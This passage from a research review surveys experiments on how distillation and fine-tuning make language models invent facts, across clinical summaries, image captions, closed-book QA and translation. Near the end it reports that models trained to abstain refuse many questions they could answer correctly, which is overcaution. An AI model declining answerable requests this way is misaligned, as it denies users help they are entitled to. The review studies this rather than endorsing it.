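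CTRL did much better on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the linguists classed 42% of its replies there as uncooperative, mostly because it copied the source text without responding to the other speaker.

Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the amplification, including patterns learned in pre-training, the method of sampling words, and a model's tendency to build on its own earlier mistakes, but they did not test these explanations. They also didn't train a student on clean replies, so the experiment can't show how much of GPT-2's 81.2% came from the training data.

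### Removing the unsupported parts by hand

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared original targets with cleaned ones in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, using records from a Boston hospital. Each example pairs a clinical account of a patient's stay with the summary a doctor wrote for the patient. Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 of these summaries against the clinical accounts and marked 271 unsupported statements and 15 that contradicted the account. The team then removed or replaced all 286 to make a cleaned version of the same 100 examples.

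Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original examples and another on the cleaned ones, then had both summarize the same 20 new cases.

| Average per summary | Trained on original examples | Trained on cleaned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Missing key facts | 3.77 | 3.73 |
| Length in words | 97.9 | 96.2 |

The student trained on cleaned data averaged 1.55 hallucinations per summary, about 40% fewer than the 2.60 of the student trained on the original examples, without leaving out more or writing shorter summaries. People had removed every hallucination they could find from the cleaned targets, so more than half of the original rate probably has some other cause. The student trained on the original examples hallucinated about as often as the doctors, who averaged 2.86, so it did not amplify the problem as GPT-2 had.

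Most of the improvement was in clinically important content. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, while vaguer unsupported wording barely changed (11 to 10). In one demonstration, a made-up patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. The student trained on the original examples told the patient to increase the dose to 1000 mg twice a day, an instruction that was not in the clinical account. The student trained on cleaned examples told the patient to keep taking medications as before.

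Twenty cases is a small sample, and the number of hallucinations varied a lot between summaries. If the two sets of summaries were independent, the difference of 1.05 would be only about one and a half standard errors. A paired comparison might be more precise, since both students summarized the same patients, but the labels are also uncertain because both annotators independently spotted only 59% of the hallucinations in the generated summaries. GPT-4, which was given five examples in its prompt instead of being trained on 100, also hallucinated less with cleaned examples. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary with the original examples and 0.40 with the cleaned ones, a difference of six hallucinations in total.

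Hegselmann and colleagues did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether training on doctors' summaries makes a model hallucinate more. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues made this comparison in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), using test cases from the same dataset and a newer, smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model produced 29 hallucinations without fine-tuning and 57 after fine-tuning on clinician-written summaries. If it summarized each of the 20 cases once, the fine-tuned model averaged 2.85 hallucinations per summary, almost exactly the rate in the doctors' own summaries.

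The whole increase was in unsupported statements, which rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions went from 8 to 7. So the model had learned to add information that wasn't in the record, but was no more likely than before to contradict it. This matches its training data, if the other doctors' summaries resemble the 100 that Hegselmann and colleagues checked, in which unsupported statements far outnumbered contradictions. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated the summaries' consistency with the record at 3.03, down from 4.08, but their fluency at 4.53, up from 4.05, which could make the summaries easier to trust.

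Seethakantha and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had not been fine-tuned. In the first, a detector flags unsupported content in a draft and the model revises it, repeating until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a set limit. This reduced hallucinations from 29 to 22, whereas revision without a detector left 31. In the second, they trained the model on pairs of drafts and revisions to prefer the revisions, so that it needs no detector when in use. This reduced hallucinations to 15. The whole reduction came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. Neither result shows that a detector could repair the fine-tuned model that produced 57 hallucinations.

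Raw counts like these can make a model look worse because its summaries include more information. GPT-5, also not fine-tuned, produced more hallucinations (36) than the small Llama model, but clinicians rated its summaries as considerably more relevant (4.08 against 3.23).

### When the expert knows more than the record

Doctors had usually done nothing wrong in writing the unsupported statements. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that a doctor may include something that nobody wrote down, that is in another part of the patient's file, or that changed just before the patient went home. Similarly, radiologists compare a scan with earlier scans that may be missing from the dataset.

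The doctor therefore has context that the student lacks, even though the student sees the clinical account, and the imitation argument applies to whatever the account leaves out. If doctors' summaries give doses that the accounts don't mention, the student can learn to make up doses.

When a teacher model fills in a founding year missing from the source text, its student also trains on a target that its input doesn't support. The doctors' additions are probably true far more often than a teacher's guesses. This makes the clinical results more troubling, because they suggest that a student can learn to invent facts even when its targets are mostly correct.

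Some supported answers can also weaken a student's use of its source. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory and less on its prompt. A student that already knows when the Louvre opened can produce "1793" without using the page, even if the page gives the year.

### Filtering by software

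Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators each spent 30 hours labeling 100 summaries, plus 6 hours settling disagreements, so larger datasets need an automatic filter. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used software to find names, dates and numbers (and, in two medical datasets, medical conditions) that appeared in a target but not in its source. They then deleted either the sentence containing the item or the whole example. They fine-tuned BART, an older summarization model, on each version of five datasets and measured how many of its outputs contained at least one unsupported item.

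| Dataset | No filter | Sentences deleted | Examples dropped | Share of examples left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.1% | 37.1% | 7% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 61% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% | 91% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% | 65% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 76.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 54% |

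The Cochrane dataset contains the closest match to the lace museum example. Some of its summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that isn't in the source text. Student models learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates. Removing every example with an unsupported item left only 245 of 3,568, but a student trained on those 245 invented less than one trained on the full set.

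The two filters had almost the same effect on XSum because its summaries are one sentence long, so deleting an unsupported sentence deletes the whole example. Neither filter helped much. Flores and Cohan started with a version of BART already trained on XSum, so it may have learned to make unsupported statements from the unfiltered summaries, and later training on filtered ones did little to undo this. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model on a filtered dataset could face the same problem.

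The CNN/DailyMail results are harder to explain. Dropping a third of the examples hardly changed the hallucination rate, while deleting sentences cut it by more than half. One possible reason is that deleting sentences shortens the training summaries. A student that writes less has fewer chances to include something unsupported, and this measure counts an output as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported item. The rise on ASSET after dropping examples may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

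Flores and Cohan also examined a method that needs no fact-checking software. Loss truncation skips training examples with unusually high loss, on the assumption that unsupported targets are harder to predict. For whole examples, the losses of supported and unsupported targets overlapped too much for this to work well. But when they looked only at the names, dates and numbers within targets, they found clearer differences. These figures give some indication of the student's confidence, because losses can be converted back into probabilities. The average losses after one pass through the data correspond to these typical probabilities:

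| Dataset | Items found in the source | Items not in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 72% | 20% |
| MedEasi | 64% | 13% |
| ASSET | 74% | 3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 24% | 16% |
| XSum | 26% | 39% |

In four of the five datasets, the student assigned higher probability to items it could copy than to items it would have to invent, as the theory implies for a source-visible student. XSum was the exception, possibly because BART had already been trained on the same summaries and had memorized some of the unsupported items. The gap in the other four datasets suggests that a student's probabilities can partly reflect whether an item was copied or invented, even when nothing in the training text marks the difference. However, Flores and Cohan measured probabilities for the training targets, not for the student's own answers about new documents, so they did not test calibration.

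Filters discard unsupported text, but a student can also learn from it if someone labels it. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used targets written by language models, which makes its data closer to a distilled dataset. Four open-weight models wrote 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the passages that the source didn't support, finding at least one in 43% of the summaries. On CNN/DailyMail articles, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries were unfaithful, compared with 64% of Llama 3.2 1B's.

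The baseline students trained only on the clean summaries. Other students also trained against the marked passages, and the most effective method added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for each unsupported token, where $p$ is the probability the student gives it. The penalty is small when $p$ is near 0 and grows steeply as $p$ approaches 1. All three methods that used the marked passages produced more faithful summaries than training on clean summaries alone. No student trained on the full set without labels, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm of training on supported and unsupported text without distinguishing them. Other researchers keep noisy examples and mark them in the training text.

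### Descriptions of images the teacher never saw

Image datasets are a more direct case of a teacher model mixing extraction and invention. To train LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, its developers gave the text-only GPT-4 human-written captions and lists of the objects in each picture with their positions. GPT-4 wrote questions, answers and long descriptions without seeing the pictures, and LLaVA was trained on this text together with the pictures. If a caption mentions a bus but not its color, GPT-4 has to leave the color out or make it up. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that many leading open models now train on synthetic data, and warns that this data can contain the teacher's hallucinations.

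Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, estimated that 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's training descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. To clean the data, they turned each object, property and relationship in a description into a question, put the questions to several vision models, and removed details that did not match the models' answers. This reduced the share of sentences with an absent object to 8.3%. They then trained two students on each version of the data and tested them on 500 new images. Training on the cleaned data instead of the original lowered the share from 35.0% to 19.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 32.6% to 22.2% for mPLUG-Owl. Reducing the share by about 70% in the training data thus reduced it by 44% in MiniGPT-4's output and 32% in mPLUG-Owl's.

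Many of the objects the teacher invented were ones that often appear in such scenes, such as cars on roads. A student can learn from these examples to usually mention a car when an image shows a road. Yu and colleagues added training images that placed objects in scenes where they rarely appear, which lowered the two students' rates further, to 16.6% and 19.3%.

A dataset builder could instead stop the teacher from inventing answers. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, used pictures from the same collection as LLaVA and again relied on text-only GPT models, but told them to include only what the caption supported and to avoid questions it couldn't answer. They trained the same student on their data and on LLaVA's, then asked it which objects were in each picture. It named an absent object in 9% of answers after training on the restricted data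 and 76% after training on LLaVA's. The restricted training answers average 5 words, compared with 61 in LLaVA's data, so shorter answers probably account for part of this difference. They can't account for all the benefit, because the student trained on restricted data also found more of the objects present (32% against 21%).

If the main problem were that the teacher had no access to the pictures, providing them should help. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) replaced LLaVA's training conversations with new ones written by GPT-4V, which can process images. Students improved on open-ended tests, but their scores fell on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The smaller student's score went from 85.9 to 84.0 and the larger one's from 85.9 to 85.3. However, POPE may be a poor guide to longer answers. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and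 colleagues, 2023) compared four models, and the one with the best scores on POPE's harder questions mentioned absent objects in 83% of its detailed descriptions, more than any of the others.

Zhai and colleagues also dispute that GPT-4 invented objects for LLaVA's dataset. They argue that it faithfully included objects from the human annotations, but that some were too small, blurred or hidden for the student to make out, so the student learned to predict such objects from the surrounding words. As evidence, they report that when they raised the image resolution from 112 to 336 pixels, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 21.7% to 16.0%.

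They based their claim about GPT-4 on inspecting the data and gave no count, so Yu and colleagues' estimate of 28.1% is better evidence that the teacher invented content. But the benefit of Yu and colleagues' cleaning fits both explanations. Their checkers were vision models of modest ability, including MiniGPT-4, which was also one of the students. Such checkers would tend to remove mentions of both objects that weren't there and real objects that the student couldn't see.

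Zhai and colleagues' students could also learn to mark the objects they were more likely to get wrong. After training on descriptions with brackets around objects that detection software had missed, a student was wrong about 64% of the objects it bracketed and 17% of the rest.

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the effect of removing details that the student can't perceive from its training captions, even when those details are true. They asked the student repeated questions about each detail in a caption, and had Google's Gemini remove the details that the student got wrong more than 20% of the time. With captions written by people, human judges found that 33.4% of the statements in LLaVA-7B's descriptions were false after training on the originals and 17.1% after training on the edited captions. With captions written by Gemini, the figures were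 19.3% and 15.8%. The judges saw only 20 images per model, so the second difference could be due to chance.

The edited captions made the descriptions less complete. With the human captions, the share of true details that LLaVA-7B mentioned fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. Even so, the result means that checking every target against its source is not enough to prevent a student from inventing details. A caption that correctly counts three limousines can still teach a student to guess if the student can only make out some vehicles.

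## Experiments with training facts the student does not already know

In closed-book training, a student learns from questions and answers without documents, so it can't tell a new true fact from an invented one. Experiments on such training mostly use true facts, but the results should also apply to invented answers wherever the harm comes from a fact being new to the student rather than false.

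### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

Researchers running these experiments must first find out which facts the model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

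| Category | Most probable answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The sorting seems accurate, since the model got no more than 3.2% of Unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning.

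Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the team stopped training at the point where the model performed best on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the Unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. Unknown facts did harm when training continued longer. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes, when it had memorized the training set.

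A simple formula fits the test accuracy, in percent, across these experiments:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and Unknown facts that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, but by at most about 6 points, compared with 14 for the kinds in the training set.

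Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. This is narrower than the usual meaning, and "forgetting" is a clearer name. They deliberately chose true facts, because a made-up answer about a familiar subject would contradict what the model knows rather than add to it. A distilled dataset can include such contradictions, for example if the teacher gives a wrong year for the Louvre and the student knows the right one, but this experiment doesn't measure their effect.

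### How much a student forgets

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used the same sorting method to measure forgetting in open-weight models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the Unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall this way when the team left out the Unknown facts.

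| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Final accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |
| Self-distillation on both kinds | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Both kinds, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and continued training on both kinds of fact with an extra penalty for moving away from the copy's next-token probabilities. The penalty is the forward KL divergence from the copy to the student. It reduced the fall from about 15 points to about 2, while the student still learned nearly all the new facts. (Distillation from a separate, stronger teacher is a different case, because that teacher's probabilities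 reflect knowledge the student lacks.)

Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected old facts, but it did so by preventing the model from learning new ones.

The pattern held in two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B. Both ended at about 85% accuracy on held-out facts after ordinary fine-tuning and about 95% with self-distillation. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model only partly knew, called MaybeKnown facts, dropping from about 64% to 43% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

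Self-distillation would not solve the museum builder's problem. It lets a student learn new answers while keeping its old knowledge, but in a mixed dataset the new answers would include the 300 invented years.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model wrote from memory. Another language model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote questions about them. The team then tested the student on 229 held-out questions that it could reliably answer at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.9% and then lowered it to 79.5%. With self-distillation, the student's final accuracy was 85.2%.

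The 7.4-point fall from the peak overstates the damage because the team measured it from the highest score that any of its runs reached. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the loss was 2.6 points, or about six questions. The 5.7-point gap between the two final scores is more convincing, but it amounts to only 13 questions. The team also didn't train on a version of Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, so this test can't show that those facts caused the decline. Alpaca's teacher had no documents, so the test doesn't compare extracted answers with invented ones.

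### Imitation, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting, which make different predictions:

- **Imitated answering.** Every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Any unknown facts should then do similar harm.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts push out old ones for lack of room. The harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
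- **Interference.** Learning about a new thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things. The harm should depend on how closely the new things resemble familiar ones.

To separate them, the team made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points when the places had random identifiers.

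The team also tried names between these extremes, made by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like one with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The losses below were measured after training on 10,000 facts of each kind.

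| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results favor interference. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector $k$, called a key, and each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

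$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. With enough such changes, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

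The formula is more useful for illustration than for predicting amounts. It implies that the total disturbance depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Given the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should do far more harm than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

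Whether the assigned country was real made almost no difference. Training on a million places with ordinary-looking names lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, whether the answers were real countries, made-up countries or random labels. This suggests that the museum student would lose old knowledge from both copied and invented years, as long as the museums were new to it and had ordinary names. A builder who deleted only the invented years would then remove 300 sources of interference and keep up to 700.

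The experiment is good evidence that interference causes most of the loss of known facts. It is much weaker evidence against the imitation argument, which predicts that a source-withheld student will answer confidently about things it has never known. A student could do that and still keep all its old knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues scored only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. They didn't test whether the trained models would name a country or decline when asked about unfamiliar places. None of the training answers was a refusal, so both the model trained on random identifiers and the one trained only on known facts would probably have named a country nearly every time.

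### Guessing from the wording of the question

The wording of questions also affects how far the damage spreads. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on repeated short biographies of about 2,000 of these people and reserved half of them for testing. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the other half. In some versions, they replaced all the facts for one attribute with facts about the 1,000 people the model had not been trained on.

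When the birth years in training were unknown to the model, its accuracy on the birth years it did know fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other attributes also fell by more than half when that attribute's training facts were unknown. It fell by at most 3.2 points on attributes whose training facts were still known. On questions about real people, places and works, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

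Mixing in known facts about the same attribute gave considerable protection, and accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of unknown facts grew. Without the known facts, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. A field of founding years for obscure museums could be such a case, because the student would already know hardly any of them.

Dang and colleagues traced part of the damage to attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. Models trained on unknown facts gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. One reason may be that an unfamiliar name doesn't help a model predict the answer until it has memorized that person, while the words "when was … born" indicate a plausible range of years. The model would then guess from the rest of the question, even for people it has already learned about.

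Their comparison of different wordings fits this explanation. After training on reasoning questions about unknown people, the model lost 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording alone can't be enough, though, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for name-like places and random identifiers. They trained until the model had learned every new fact, whereas Dang and colleagues usually stopped after three passes, and a habit of guessing may matter more at that stage.

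Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. When the first 80% of the training data was unknown facts and the last 20% was known facts, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was slightly higher on the real-world questions. The same data in random order did worse, so the benefit came partly from the timing. A 5% share of known facts also helped, as did known facts about other attributes. However, like Kaplan and colleagues, the team tested only whether the model still used what it knew, so a model repaired this way might guess about people it knows nothing about as readily as before.

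### Changing the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did study what a model says about things it doesn't know. They propose that during fine-tuning a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions, namely the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

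$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best blind guess simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. For a student of the museum dataset, it would be a spread of plausible founding years.

They tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions with answers labeled A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model, before fine-tuning, gave the right answer less than about 70% probability. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C, while the answers to familiar questions remained evenly spread. When tested on new questions, both models favored the right letter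 if the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved towards giving each letter 25% probability, and the other model moved towards giving B and C 50% each, even when the right answer was A or D.

Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They compared three sets of training labels:

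| Training labels | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more replies of "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed regardless of familiarity | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The last row matters most for distilled datasets. Its model had seen as many examples of "I don't know" as the model in the row above, but it hadn't learned when to say it. The theory predicts the same result for a source-withheld student if the builder of a museum dataset leaves the 300 missing years blank. The blanks would partly teach the student when to decline if the museums whose pages give no year are also the ones it knows least about, which may well be true of small museums with sparse websites.

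This is the closest evidence on how a student would be affected if a builder labeled a teacher's guesses differently from its sourced answers. It suggests that the student's default answer would change if the student could recognize from the question alone the kind of case in which the teacher guessed. But Kang and colleagues chose their labels by testing the student, and their experiment included no guesses by a teacher.

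Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar relabeling, and their results indicate roughly how large the effect is. Half of their training facts were Unknown, and in one version they replaced those answers with "I don't know". The table gives shares of all test questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Relabeled, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
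| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Relabeled, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabeling removed more than 60% of the wrong answers, but it also lowered right answers by 4 to 7 points. Longer training also did less damage to the relabeled model, which was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered at both stopping points.

Rewards can also change the default. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and taking away 3 for a wrong one. When declining also lost 3 points, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, they declined more as questions became less familiar. That makes sense, because a guess then has a better expected score than declining only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right.

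### Longer answers and the cost of declining

A long answer usually mixes facts the student knows with facts it doesn't, so replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would also discard the facts it knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed only the claims the student didn't seem to know. They broke 3,468 human-written training answers into claims and questioned the student, Qwen3-4B, about each one. Another model then rewrote the answers without the claims the student couldn't consistently recall, which were about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. It could also replace an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

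The team then asked for biographies of 500 people. After training on the original answers, the student refused 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims it made. After training on the rewritten answers, it refused 252, and the supported share rose to 56.2%. Those percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The experiment shows that training data can affect how readily a student writes about people it doesn't know, which Kaplan and colleagues did not measure. Since the rewritten data could include refusals, it is unclear how much of the change came from removing unknown claims and how much from showing the student how to refuse.

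Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline questions it could have answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions for systems that combine retrieved documents with a model's own knowledge, includes results for several models trained to abstain. One of these, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align declined. When Trust-Align did answer, it was about as accurate as the original. These models are given documents, so the result applies more directly to source-visible students, but a builder who adds abstention labels for any student should check how many correct answers are lost.

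### Whether the student can tell what it knows

To decline at the right time, the student needs some signal of what it knows, and training on new facts can weaken that signal. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and used the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as a confidence score. They measured the quality of the scores by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

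Fine-tuning on facts raised accuracy in all seven tested models but lowered AUROC in six. Most of the declines were small (0.016 to 0.042), but Qwen 2.5-3B's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519.

In a separate test, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-7B on TriviaQA questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 87.4%. On questions it hadn't trained on, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6% and AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519. A score based on the model's output probabilities also fell, from 0.730 to 0.541, leaving almost no usable signal of which of the student's answers were wrong.

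This experiment comes closest of the group to measuring calibration, but AUROC measures only whether scores are in the right order. A model could have a perfect AUROC and still be far too confident about everything. The training answers were also all true, so the experiment can't show whether invented ones would weaken the signal further.

Fu and colleagues reversed the damage to AUROC by following the factual training with training on the yes-or-no judgment. All seven models ended with a higher AUROC than they had started with and kept most of their gains in accuracy. The extra training requires labels showing which questions the updated student can answer, and a builder can get those only by testing the student after it has learned the new facts.

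## Experiments comparing teachers, students and undistilled baselines

A student that makes things up may have learned to do so from its teacher, or it may be too small for the task. To separate these causes, researchers can train a baseline model of the student's size on the original data instead of the teacher's output. Dankers and Raunak (2025) made this comparison in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* for five language pairs, using 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each.

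A large teacher was first trained on existing translations, then translated every source sentence again. A smaller student learned from the teacher's translations, and a baseline of the same size learned from the existing ones. The student and baseline differed only in their training targets. Both received the sentence they had to translate, so the student was source-visible.

The students translated better than the baselines on average, which is the usual reason for distilling a model. They also showed four faults more often than the baselines did. The ± figures give the variation around each average.

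| Measure | What it counts | Students compared with baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Training sentences for which the model exactly reproduces the existing translation | +3.4% (±0.9) |
| Extractive memorization | Share of replicated translations that the model still produces after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence | +57.0% (±15.4) |
| Oscillatory hallucination | Translations that repeat a two-word sequence at least ten times when the source has no such repetition | +31.0% (±25.7) |
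| Natural hallucination | Source sentences whose translation appears at least five times in the model's output | +13.8% (±5.0) |

These are relative increases in rare events. If a baseline produced oscillatory hallucinations for 100 sentences in a million, a student with the average increase would produce them for 131. In one example, an English sentence about appointing stewards became a German sentence about saints that kept repeating "in der Regel" ("as a rule"). The increase varied widely, and students translating from Polish to English showed none.

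Natural hallucinations are stock sentences unconnected to the source. The teachers produced more of them than either smaller model, so the students may have inherited some. Inheritance is a less obvious explanation for oscillatory hallucinations, because the teachers produced the fewest, and how the teachers generated text mattered more. In the main experiments, they always chose the most likely next word. When they instead used a wider beam search, which compares several partial translations before choosing one, the students' rate of oscillatory hallucinations fell below the baselines' rate.

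Extractive memorization is closest to invention, because the model outputs something its input no longer contains. For instance, after Dankers and Raunak removed the words specifying football from a Polish phrase, the model still translated it as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The increase in extractive memorization among students is surprising because they had seen only about 18% of the existing translations, the ones their teachers happened to reproduce.

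Students also memorized the teacher's own wording, which accounted for 59% of their extractively memorized examples. In one case, the source was "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic AmarillasLatinas.net", and the teacher's German translation kept the web address. When given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", the student completed the country's name and added the address, while the teacher completed only the name.

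In this example, the teacher correctly copied an address from its source, and the student later produced the same address without a source for it. A museum student could likewise give 1974 after seeing only the start of the clock museum's page, and could give the same year for another museum whose page starts the same way. Checking every training answer against its source would not prevent this, because the extracted answer would pass the check.

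### Faults that students did not copy

The students did better than both their teachers and the baselines on source sentences that were paired with poor translations in the original data. One French sentence about a cheese called Pikauba was paired with a German sentence about the world's most expensive cheese, made from donkey's milk. On an automatic quality scale, the student's translation scored 0.62, while the teacher's and the baseline's both scored 0.47. The teacher had filtered out some of the errors in the original data, and the student then filtered out more.

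Dankers and Raunak also looked at each teacher's 10,000 least confident translations. The students reproduced very few of them, and their own versions were often better. A translation student can read the source sentence and apply what it learned from millions of others. A source-withheld museum student lacks this help, so the result may not mean that students in general ignore a teacher's guesses. The museum student couldn't learn when the lace museum opened from the other 999 museum records, so if it failed to reproduce 1968, it would probably produce another unsupported year.

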